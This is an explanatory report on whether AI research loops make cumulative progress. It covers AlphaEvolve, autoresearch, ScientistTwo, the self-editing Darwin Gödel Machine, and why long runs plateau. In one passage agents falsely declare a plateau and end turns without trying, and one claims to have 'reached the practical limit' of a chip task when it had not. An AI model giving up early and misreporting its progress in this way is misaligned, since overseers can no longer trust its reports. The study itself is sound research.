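In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if people copy the most common behaviour or copy only a parent. They cite studies of small-scale societies which suggest that people learn mainly from their parents.

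Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already addressed learning from parents. If people copy the best person some fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, p multiplies the whole right-hand side of the formula. This slows change but leaves the critical population the same unless p is zero. They also cited evidence that learners seek out successful people. Aka foragers in Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

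*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* takes up a separate objection from Bentley and O'Brien, that the result might disappear if the lopsided bell curve were replaced with an ordinary one. Henrich had tried one alternative, the logistic distribution, and got the same qualitative pattern. With an ordinary bell curve, the best of N people still pulls ahead as N grows, but more slowly.

The data don't settle whether larger populations develop more complex technology. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Henrich and colleagues answer that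 census counts are the wrong measure, because the relevant population size, N, is the number of people who share information.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing planes from the previous "generation". Those who saw one earlier plane made planes that flew further over the generations. Those who saw two or four didn't improve, although they had better planes available to copy, which is evidence against the idea that more examples are better. They may have had too much to keep in mind. The one-plane group also improved about as much as people who practised alone, so results can get better over generations even if copying gives no advantage over practice.

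For research loops, the important question in this dispute is whether learners can tell who is best. Henrich acknowledges that assuming they always can makes accumulation look easier. A reliable score makes the best work fairly easy to identify. Agents working on unscored questions have to find the best papers by reading them, and if they choose no better than at random, a bigger archive mostly gives them more to read.

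### The best of forty

A score can also pick the wrong winner. Suppose there are 40 methods, all of which would get exactly 70% on an unlimited supply of questions. You test each one on 500 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of the methods will score between 68% and 72%, and a few will land further out. For 40 independent results, the highest is on average about 2.16 standard errors above the middle. That puts the expected best score near 74.4%, although no method is better than any other.

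The best score so far can never fall, so any variation between attempts will make it rise. On average it reaches 71.2% after two attempts, 73.2% after ten, 73.8% after twenty and 74.4% after forty. The resulting curve looks like that of a research programme in which the easy discoveries came first and the rest took more work. AgentRxiv's run of 40 papers also used a 500-question benchmark, so luck could account for part of a gain there.

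The figure of 74.4% assumes that the methods' scores vary independently, as they would if each method were tested on a different set of 500 questions. Usually all forty are tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score and doesn't help any one method stand out. The expected best score therefore depends on how often one method gets a question right and another gets it wrong. If results were independent at 70% accuracy, two methods would differ in this way on 42% of questions. If they differ on only 21%, the expected best score drops to about 73.1%, and if they differ on 8%, it drops to about 71.9%. It would be even lower for forty nearly identical prompts.

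But a loop that keeps adjusting its method to the same 500 questions may gradually fit their quirks, which can raise the score more than luck would.

Real improvement isn't necessarily cumulative either. Suppose the 40 methods do differ in quality, with true accuracies typically about 2 points above or below 70%. If an agent develops each method independently of the others, the highest test score will be around 76.2%, and the method that gets it will have a true accuracy of about 73.0%. Roughly half of the apparent gain is then real, but none of it is cumulative, because no method built on any other.

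### Five tests

To show that a loop makes cumulative progress, an experiment has to rule out these other explanations. Five tests would do most of the work:

1. Remove access to earlier results. Run a late cycle several times with the archive and several times with an empty one, keeping everything else the same. If the results are equally good, the archive isn't contributing anything.
2. Match the budget with independent attempts. Add up what the whole loop cost, including the time agents spent reading, and spend the same amount on attempts that each start from scratch. Choose the best of them by the same rule that the loop uses.
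3. Use fresh test data. Keep back some questions that play no part in the run, and use them to compare the starting method with the final one. In the example of 40 equal methods, the winner should fall back to about 70%.
4. Trace whether later work uses earlier work. Find the part of a later method that came from an earlier paper, take it out, and see whether performance drops.
5. Hold the model fixed. Use the same language model, tools and amount of human help from beginning to end.

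The first test is close to the usual definition of cumulative culture. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes it as later learners doing better than their predecessors because of what they have seen of earlier work. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that nobody can run this test cleanly on people, since every volunteer has already spent a lifetime learning from others. It's much easier to start an agent with an empty archive, but its language model keeps everything it learned in training. The test therefore measures only what the archive adds to that knowledge, so a loop that spends a month rediscovering textbook results will probably fail.

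On scored tasks, a loop can pass the first test without making cumulative progress. An agent with the archive can resubmit the best earlier method unchanged, which will usually beat starting from nothing, even if that method was only the luckiest of forty unrelated attempts. The second test detects this because the independent attempts have the same chance of a lucky result. If they do as well as the loop, passing results along gave no advantage. If late cycles do worse with the archive than without it, the archive may be misleading the agents, for example because false findings are accumulating in it.

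Scores on fresh questions still vary by chance. A new set of 500 has a standard error of about 2 points, so it can't reliably detect a one-point improvement. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.65 points.

Citations are an unreliable shortcut for the fourth test because an agent can cite a paper without using it. A publication can also have a large influence on a field and move it in the wrong direction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Removing the borrowed part takes more work but gives a much clearer answer, as it did when Wang and colleagues switched off POET's transfers.

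The fifth test matters because newer models tend to write higher-scoring papers, so a loop that switches to a newer model halfway through could appear to be learning from its archive. The exception is a loop that retrains the model on the loop's own results. The retrained model is part of what the loop has accumulated, so the fair comparison is with the model the loop started from.

When a research question has no score, progress on it has to be judged another way. Experts could compare the agents' early and late papers without knowing which are which, though they would have to agree beforehand whether to look for solved problems, true claims or better explanations. Instead of using fresh test questions, another team could check whether a finding holds up in a new experiment, on a network or dataset that the agents never used.

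## What do loops achieve when every attempt is scored?

When every attempt gets an automatic score, a research loop can discard a bad idea without anyone having to understand what's wrong with it. Many of the strongest results from research loops depend on this. In a typical loop of this kind, a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program, and the loop keeps the versions that score well.

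### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is an early example. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it showed in 2023 that a language model could write functions that lead to new, provably correct results on an open scientific problem. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more powerful successor.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. They also write an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible graph, meaning a network of points joined by lines, that has some property. The evaluator runs the program to get a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. The system then repeats these steps:

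1. Pick a parent from a database of earlier programs, favouring high scorers, and pick a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, and ask a language model for an improvement.
3. Apply the model's edits to a copy of the parent. The edits are usually a list of passages to find and replace.
4. Run the evaluator on the new program, starting with quick, easy tests so that hopeless versions don't use up much computing time.
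5. If the new program does well enough, store it in the database with its score.

In one of Novikov and colleagues' examples, the parent program trains a neural network that classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and the prompt also includes an older version that scored 79.6%. The model's proposed change increases the network's building blocks from three to six and adds a penalty on large weights to stop it from memorising its training images. The change may not improve accuracy, but the evaluator tests this by scoring the new program.

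If the system always copied the top scorer, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to keep some variety. One is to run several separate populations, called islands, which typically exchange programs only occasionally. The other is MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program found for each combination of features, such as program length.

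FunSearch could evolve only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. It also improves with a better language model, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from a larger one. This makes AlphaEvolve more useful, but it also means that some of its success comes from the model rather than the loop.

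### What AlphaEvolve has found

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to construct a mathematical object better than any known one. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the ties may be cases where no better construction exists. One improvement was on the 11-dimensional kissing problem, which is to find how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size.

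The most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which Novikov and colleagues call the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Large matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly, so the reduction compounds. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of operations for two n × n matrices as roughly n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38, and fell short on two.

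For very large matrices, theorists had other methods with an exponent of about 2.37. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the exponent slightly further. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a better bound on the exponent. Each new version inherited code from its parent and started its search from the best solution the parent had found.

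The record lasted only until October, when OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AlphaEvolve had been making small gains while a far larger one was available, and its score could not have shown this.

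*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

People still do a lot of the work, much of it on the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Some learned what they should have asked for only by watching the system solve the wrong problem.

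### One agent and one file

Karpathy's autoresearch loop is simpler still. It keeps one current version of the program instead of a population. The agent may change anything in the file that trains a small language model, but not the file that prepares the data. A third file holds a human's instructions in plain text. In Karpathy's description, quoted by *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the code, trains for five minutes, checks the result, and keeps or discards the change.

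The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. A better model needs fewer bits, and scores remain comparable if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. The agent can't edit the evaluation code, so it can't improve the score by making the test easier. According to techntrek (2026), the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night.

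In Karpathy's two-day run, just under 3% of the 700 experiments produced a useful change. The 11% speed-up on a larger model is more convincing, because changes that helped the small model only by luck would probably not have helped another model. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran 37 experiments overnight on company data and got a 19% performance gain.

The log of a shorter run, reproduced by Garry's List, records 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. Most of the improvements are changes to settings. The agent halved the amount of text the model processes between updates, which leaves time for more updates in five minutes. It raised some learning rates and lowered a starting value. It also shortened the span of earlier text that some layers use, from half the full length to a quarter, and later to an eighth.

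This is a modest kind of accumulation. Every experiment starts from all the improvements kept so far, and the best value of one setting often depends on the others, so earlier choices somewhat influence later ones. But the agent could have tried an eighth straight away, and none of these steps required a discovery that an earlier step had made possible.

The same method works on some problems outside language models. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares autoresearch with teams of agents on biomedical tasks. On detecting cancer in tissue images, autoresearch reached the 99th percentile of the leaderboard and a gold medal, nearly matching the teams. On outlining organs in scans of the gut, both reached only the 5th percentile.

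### Loops that try to beat published research

A five-minute experiment is cheap enough that an agent can try nearly everything it thinks of. Testing a new research method can take hours or days, so a loop has to decide which ideas deserve a test. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, built a system for this, with an archive of thousands of findings from human papers and its own experiments. In each cycle, a language model reads from the archive, proposes ideas, and rates each from 0 to 100 for usefulness (v_u), quality (v_q) and exploration value (v_e), meaning how much a test would reveal about unfamiliar territory. The system then tests the idea with the highest value of

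w_u·v_u + w_q·v_q + κ·v_e.

The weights w_u and w_q control how much it favours ideas that already look good, and κ how much it favours exploring. Untested ideas stay in the archive. If a tested idea beats the existing method, agents run further experiments and write a paper, which also goes into the archive.

Weng and colleagues gave the system three recent human methods to improve on. It generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100, and produced 21 advances, or about 2% of the ideas it tested and 0.4% of those it proposed. The process used more than 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Three human experts supervised it and filtered out hallucinated results.

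The gains varied widely. Accuracy at identifying which agent caused a team of agents to fail rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on one set of cases. A language model generated text only 1.9% faster. In detecting AI-written text, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one rose from 0.800 to 0.863.

The text detectors are the best candidate for cumulative progress, because the system produced three in two weeks, each better than the last. The first made the underlying statistics more robust. The next two treated the text as a signal, an approach different enough that it's hard to know how much the first contributed. Weng and colleagues also found that the number of valuable discoveries grew almost in proportion to computing power. They present this as good news, which it is for someone with a large budget, but unrelated attempts would give the same pattern, since twice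 as many should produce about twice as many successes.

A year later, success was much more common. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked their system to improve on the methods in 107 papers accepted by leading machine-learning conferences. It succeeded on 86. For each paper, agents list the weaknesses of the human method, propose ideas to fix them, and test the most novel ideas on a small part of the benchmark before running all of it. Later rounds draw on the results of all earlier rounds, including the failures. A run took two to three days on average and cost about $3,800.

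The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. The system also picks its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, which lets luck inflate the smaller gains, as it did for the best of forty equal methods. But an audit re-ran the code for 49 papers and reproduced the reported scores for all of them, so the results aren't made up.

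Every run in the main experiment began from a human paper, and runs on one problem did not use what the system had learned on another. For cumulative progress, the 86 successes therefore count as separate first steps.

Nam and colleagues built one chain of three runs, each starting from the previous run's result. The task was incremental tokenization, which is splitting text, as it arrives, into the pieces that language models read. The first run beat the human method by 10.9%, the second improved on the first by 9.6%, and the third added 8.2%. If all three gains refer to the same measure, they compound to an improvement of about 31.5% over the human method.

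This is the paper's most direct evidence that a loop can build on its own methods, and it's encouraging that the third step was still nearly as large as the first. But it comes from one chain on one problem. Nam and colleagues compare each method with the one before it. They don't compare it with the best of three separate runs started from the human method, which is needed to tell how much the second and third runs gained from their predecessors. Within single runs, gains shrank from round to round. Long runs of other loops also tend to reach a plateau, as *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports for single agents and parallel teams.

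### Do the gains feed back into the loop?

A better matrix multiplication method doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one. For progress to speed up, the loop would have to improve the system that searches for new methods.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each rewrite on a coding benchmark instead.

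The run starts with one simple agent in the archive. In each round the system picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The reasoning is that modifying an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

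After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues then switched off parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
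|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Polyglot is a second benchmark, with tasks in several programming languages.

Without the archive of earlier versions, almost all of the progress disappears, partly because one bad modification harms every later version. Always starting from the best version avoids that problem but still scores about ten points lower on SWE-bench than the full system, so keeping weaker versions helps. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, which fits Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones.

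In the third row, the original agent writes every modification, which removes the feedback because improvements never make the improver better. The score still rises by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Feedback therefore seems to account for the other 11 points, a bit over a third of the gain. That effect may not hold up, since the SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results.

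Some of the Polyglot gain was luck or overfitting. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the original agent scored 14.2%. It had also adapted to the language model used for testing during the run. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced that model, the best agent scored 36.8%, against 35.6% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run kept a much larger advantage, solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks against 19.0% for the original agent.

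The feedback can also improve only part of the system, because the language model stays frozen and the agents can't change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive. Later systems loosen the second restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that modifies them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses its parents with a measure based on whole family lines of agents.

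*Organon* (2026) describes an agent that revises parts of its own search, including the memory it hands to later workers. On one task, this memory kept only the first line of each report, which was always the same statement about verification. Later workers learned nothing from it until the agent noticed the problem and began keeping the line that described the change instead.

Another option is to train the model on the loop's results. *Scientist World* (2026) turns published papers into tasks and rewards a small model when its ideas, carried out by a stronger model, improve on the human method. After training, the small model's ideas matched the level of leading AI systems on the median task it hadn't trained on. The loop's results therefore change the model that proposes the next idea, but the model that runs the experiments stays fixed.

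The largest loop of this kind is an AI company that uses its models to build the next ones. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

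Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The October report is better evidence on whether progress is accelerating because it is based on a measured index. But the two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

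### A better program or a better explanation

These loops reliably accumulate artefacts, such as faster programs, denser arrangements of spheres or more capable coding agents. These can be extremely valuable. An arrangement of spheres also proves that its density is achievable, and anyone can check it. But the arrangement doesn't explain why it works or what to try in the next dimension.

A rising score can also hide mundane causes. In *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026), an autoresearch-style loop ran about 50 experiments in 72 hours to improve an agent's long-term memory. On one benchmark, the score rose from 0.117 to 0.598, and the most important step was fixing a one-line bug that had made answers nine times too long. On another, the largest gain came from returning the original dialogue instead of summaries, which increased word overlap with the reference answers. Both changes were worth making,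 but neither shows much about how memory should work.

A larger gain also does not mean a more interesting idea. Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that mostly adjusts existing code. On four papers from one conference, AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0%, though it changed at most a few lines of configuration. The median gain from ScientistTwo's new methods was 2.2%.

Scored loops can still produce evidence that helps explain why a method works. ScientistTwo runs ablations on its winning method and drops the parts that don't help, so a reader learns which parts matter. Someone then has to work out why they matter, and the benchmark score can't be used to check that explanation.

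## Why do long runs stop improving?

Loops that try to improve a score usually make most of their gains early. After that, the best score so far can stay level for hundreds of experiments. Some of this slowdown is to be expected, because the best score would also rise quickly and then slow if the attempts were random.

The agent may also be close to the best score the task allows, in which case there's nothing to fix. It may instead be anchored on its session, so that every new proposal follows from what it has already tried and thought. Or the problem may be the rule for keeping changes. A loop that accepts a change only when the score goes up gets stuck once every small change makes things worse, even if a big one would help. Several experiments from 2026 help distinguish these explanations.

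### Starting again from the best program

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, an October 2026 study, compares three ways of spending the same amount of money. In the first, a single agent works in one long session. In the second, four agents work in parallel without seeing each other's programs. In the third, four agents can read one another's programs and scores, and the team "forgets" three times. Each time, the software clears every agent's session and the record of earlier programs, keeping only the best program and its score. Four agents with empty sessions then continue from that program.

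The researchers ran each arrangement three times on four tasks, for $20 or $40 a run. In one task, taken from a programming contest, the agents write a program that adds dots to a grid by completing rectangles. In another, they speed up a small program for a simulated chip, scored by the number of clock cycles it takes. The others are a sliding puzzle and Karpathy's language-model training task.

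Extra agents didn't prevent the slowdown. Over the second half of their budget, the parallel agents improved their average best score on the rectangle task by only 1.2% and cut the chip program's cycles by 2.4%, but they kept improving on the sliding puzzle. The teams' curves also flattened before each restart, even though their members could read each other's work.

The team that forgot did best on every task, and on average finished 10% ahead of the parallel agents and 22% ahead of the single agent. This comparison mixes the effects of communication and forgetting, so the researchers ran a cleaner test on the rectangle task. They took stalled runs and extended each in two ways from the same state, with 30 more proposals per agent.

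| Stalled run | Gain from continuing | Gain from forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four parallel agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting costs less because the model no longer has to process a long session at every turn.

This is strong evidence for anchoring. Both extensions began with the same best program and used the same model, so a ceiling can't explain why one of them gained several times as much. The experiment covers only one task, with three repeats, and the team's gain varied a lot between them (standard deviation 6.9 points). It also removes the sessions and the old programs together, so it can't show which of them was holding the agents back.

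In the logs, anchoring seems to show up as smaller edits and shorter reasoning. Before the team's first restart on the rectangle task, its typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning per proposal fell from about 28,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) to 7,000. In the ten proposals after the split, agents that had forgotten changed a median of 40 lines, while those that continued changed 6. The larger edits shrank again as the new sessions grew.

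On the chip task, the single agents mostly stopped trying. They submitted no program in 532 of their 763 turns, and those turns used about two-thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent looked at one file at most, declared a plateau and ended its turn. One agent wrote at 1,710 cycles that it had "reached the practical limit" of the machine. It later got down to 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077, so an agent's claim that it has reached the limit is weak evidence that it has.

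### Idea basins

Long runs can stop improving well below the highest score possible. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on the sliding puzzle, and the runs levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100.0. The gaps stayed wide even after a lot more computing.

To find out what the runs were doing differently, Cai and colleagues mapped their programs. A language model first rewrote up to 51 programs from each run as plain descriptions of the method, which removed superficial similarities in the code. It then compared descriptions three at a time and ranked the pairs by similarity. An algorithm placed the programs on a flat map so that distances matched these rankings as well as possible. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of the judgements the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 50% expected by chance.

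On most of the maps, each run's programs cluster in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. The agent picks an approach early and spends the rest of the run refining it. On the rectangle task, the two best runs were in one basin and all the others were in another.

The maps depend on one language model's measure of similarity, and the basins aren't always this distinct. On a factory-scheduling task, they overlapped so much that Cai and colleagues drew no conclusions from them.

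Their remedy, fork-and-flush, works as follows:

1. Start four agents from nothing, let each work for a while, and make the one with the highest score the leader.
2. Let the leader work alone until a third of the total budget is gone.
3. Make four copies of the leader's files (the fork) and start an agent on each copy with an empty session (the flush). Give each about 6% of the budget.
4. Make the best of these four the new leader and drop the other three.
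5. Let the new leader work alone, then fork and flush once more when two-thirds of the budget is gone.

Unlike the team that forgets, these agents inherit all of the leader's files and not just its best program.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, with runs lasting several hours to several days. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78. A single run with the whole budget averaged 0.47, and the best of four independent runs, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 0.54.

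These numbers also test for cumulative progress, because they compare each method with independent attempts on the same budget. The ordinary long run showed no cumulative progress by this test, since four short runs that shared no information did slightly better. Fork-and-flush did show it, since its later agents started from the leader's work and beat agents that had started from scratch.

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. On the other, a code-breaking task with 200 instances, the single long run solved 155 on average and fork-and-flush solved 145. Keeping what the agent had worked out in its session may have helped more on that task than starting fresh.

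On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tried each half of the method separately. The single run averaged 0.45, flushing alone 0.55, forking alone 0.57, and the two together 0.71. Results varied a lot by task. Flushing alone beat the single run on six tasks and lost on five. On the rectangle task, the full method averaged 57.5, though its runs varied widely, while the other three versions scored between 23 and 25. On another contest problem, flushing alone was by far the best, with 160.8 against 129.7 for the full method.

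The combination probably succeeds because a fresh agent is more likely to try something different. Most different things don't work, so it helps to start several agents and choose among them by score. One run on a packing puzzle, in which the program places irregular shapes in the smallest possible rectangle, fits this explanation well. Three of the four fresh agents stayed close to the leader's approach. The fourth moved 43 times as far across the map as a typical step, into another basin, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

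Simpler remedies did less. The software already condensed long sessions into summaries periodically, but the runs stayed in their basins. In each later round, two of the four fresh agents were also explicitly told to pick a different approach. One of those two won in 81 of 178 rounds (46%), compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect.

Waiting for a plateau before stepping in didn't work well either. In 15 of 25 early trials, the budget ran out before the plateau detector triggered, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting its timer.

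### Ten weeks on one problem

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks and 100 experiments as it tried to improve an image classifier with an unusual design. Classifiers of this family normally compare different places in a picture, but this one could only compare channels, the separate features that the network extracts from the picture. The researchers chose this design partly because the agent couldn't fall back on a well-known recipe.

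The agent tested one change at a time, kept it if accuracy rose, and undid it otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, accuracy rose by 26.9 percentage points in total. The agent's first idea, adding a feedforward layer (a common component) to each block of the network, accounted for 21.4 of those points, or about 80%.

Twelve more hypotheses brought smaller gains, and then progress nearly stopped. Of the next 29 hypotheses, 6 worked, and those 6 together added about one point. Almost all the proposals in this phase changed settings rather than the model's code.

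The researchers then gave the agent access to papers and code repositories, told it to ground its ideas in the literature, and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of hypotheses that involved changing code rose from 5% to 76%, with the same underlying model.

Safdar and Saadeldin call the next phase a recovery, which is fair with some qualifications. The success rate was 38%, up from 21% during the stall, but it had been 36% over the whole period before the intervention. A typical success still added only about 0.2 points. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6% over 25 hypotheses, a gain of 1.5 points, which is about 50% more than the stall had produced with 29.

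However, accuracy points get harder to gain as accuracy approaches 100%. Those 1.5 points removed about 30% of the remaining errors, while the gains during the stall removed about 17%. Either way, the agent's earlier difficulties didn't mean it had exhausted the problem.

The changes were all made together, so it's impossible to tell which ones helped. The result also comes from a single run, as Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge. Wider tools didn't prevent another stall. When the project moved to ImageNet, a much larger image collection, only 2 of 18 hypotheses worked, and accuracy rose by 0.26 points in total, even though the researchers were by then explicitly asking for bold structural ideas. After its last success, the agent tried five variations on the same component, and all five failed. During this stretch, it wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator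 family", but then proposed another variation.

People don't always have to intervene. In *Organon*, where the agent can revise its own search procedure, several long plateaus ended after such a revision. One search had gone 41 attempts without a new record until the agent began showing its workers the code of the strongest other candidates. Another search's 20-attempt plateau ended after the agent stopped concentrating on a leading program that was no longer yielding improvements. Plateaus can also end by luck, so the timing is only suggestive evidence that the revisions helped.

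### Is hill climbing to blame?

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule it had to follow, which was to keep a change only if it beat the current best. This is hill climbing, a search method that stops when no small change improves the result, even if a very different solution would be better. It can't return to an abandoned branch or combine two ideas that fail separately but would work together.

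The rule can't explain everything in that run. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to safe ones for several turns, although nothing in the rules required this. Safdar and Saadeldin describe their division of the blame as a hypothesis for others to test.

Li (2026) tested the rule more directly in *Greedy Is a Strong Default* by comparing hill climbing with simulated annealing. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse result, often at first and less often later, so that the search can escape local optima. On a task to write rules for diagnosing breast cancer, hill climbing averaged 95.9% accuracy and annealing 94.1%, and annealing took twice as many rounds. Across Li's four tasks, neither annealing nor parallel agents helped, and they needed two to three times as many evaluations.

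This result is useful for anyone who wants to tune a program quickly. It is less informative about long runs, because most of the improvement came in the first round and the hill-climbing runs on the cancer task ended after about three rounds, before the agent had much time to get stuck.

Li's explanation is that a language model's proposals already cluster around conventional choices, so a search with a looser rule has few valleys to cross. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that language models used as optimisers covered less of the search space than the conventional methods it tested. The models did well where many different solutions were good enough, and poorly where the best solution was isolated. Some of the search's greediness therefore seems to come from the model.

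In longer runs, the rule for choosing which versions to build on probably does matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when it could branch from weaker versions of itself. On the chip task in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, after a restart from 1,201 cycles, one agent tried a completely new way of reading data. Its first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and a strict hill climber would have discarded the idea there. The second version only matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a small trick from a teammate and reached 1,136, the biggest single improvement of that round.

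The restart experiment can't show how much the acceptance rule contributes, because both extensions handled candidates in the same way. Fork-and-flush loosens the rule by giving each new agent time to get worse before it gets better, but it also runs four agents at once, so the two effects can't be separated. The missing experiment is a run of several hundred attempts in which only the acceptance rule changes.

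### A stall that the score doesn't show

Hill climbing on a score can also cause progress to stop while the curve is still rising. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran loops like Karpathy's for 500 iterations on four language-model tasks. They grouped the proposed edits by purpose and found that the number of groups still in use fell by 50% to 70%, although the code changes looked as varied as ever.

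By iteration 300, the gains on the loop's own score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. Part of that gap is expected, because the separate tests measured related skills rather than the same skill on fresh questions, and a real improvement at one kind of problem may carry over only partly to another. Even so, a loop's own score can greatly overstate how much the system has improved.

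He and colleagues then changed the loop to favour neglected kinds of edit, reject near-repeats, and return to an earlier version if the gap grew too large. This prevented about 69% of the loss in variety and barely slowed the loop's progress on its own score. So working with a score doesn't inevitably cause the narrowing.

### Forget everything, or keep better notes?

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the case for forgetting. It gave agents a fixed 32,000 tokens for the history of a run and compared three ways of filling them. The first kept the most recent attempts in full and dropped the older ones. The second kept the most recent attempts in full and a running summary of the older ones. The third kept a short digest of every attempt and let the agent reopen any of them in full.

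The digests performed best in all six combinations of three models and two sets of tasks. They beat dropping old attempts by 8.6% on average and 19.2% in the best case, while the running summary beat it by only 0.3% on average. So here the agents did better when they could consult more of their past attempts.

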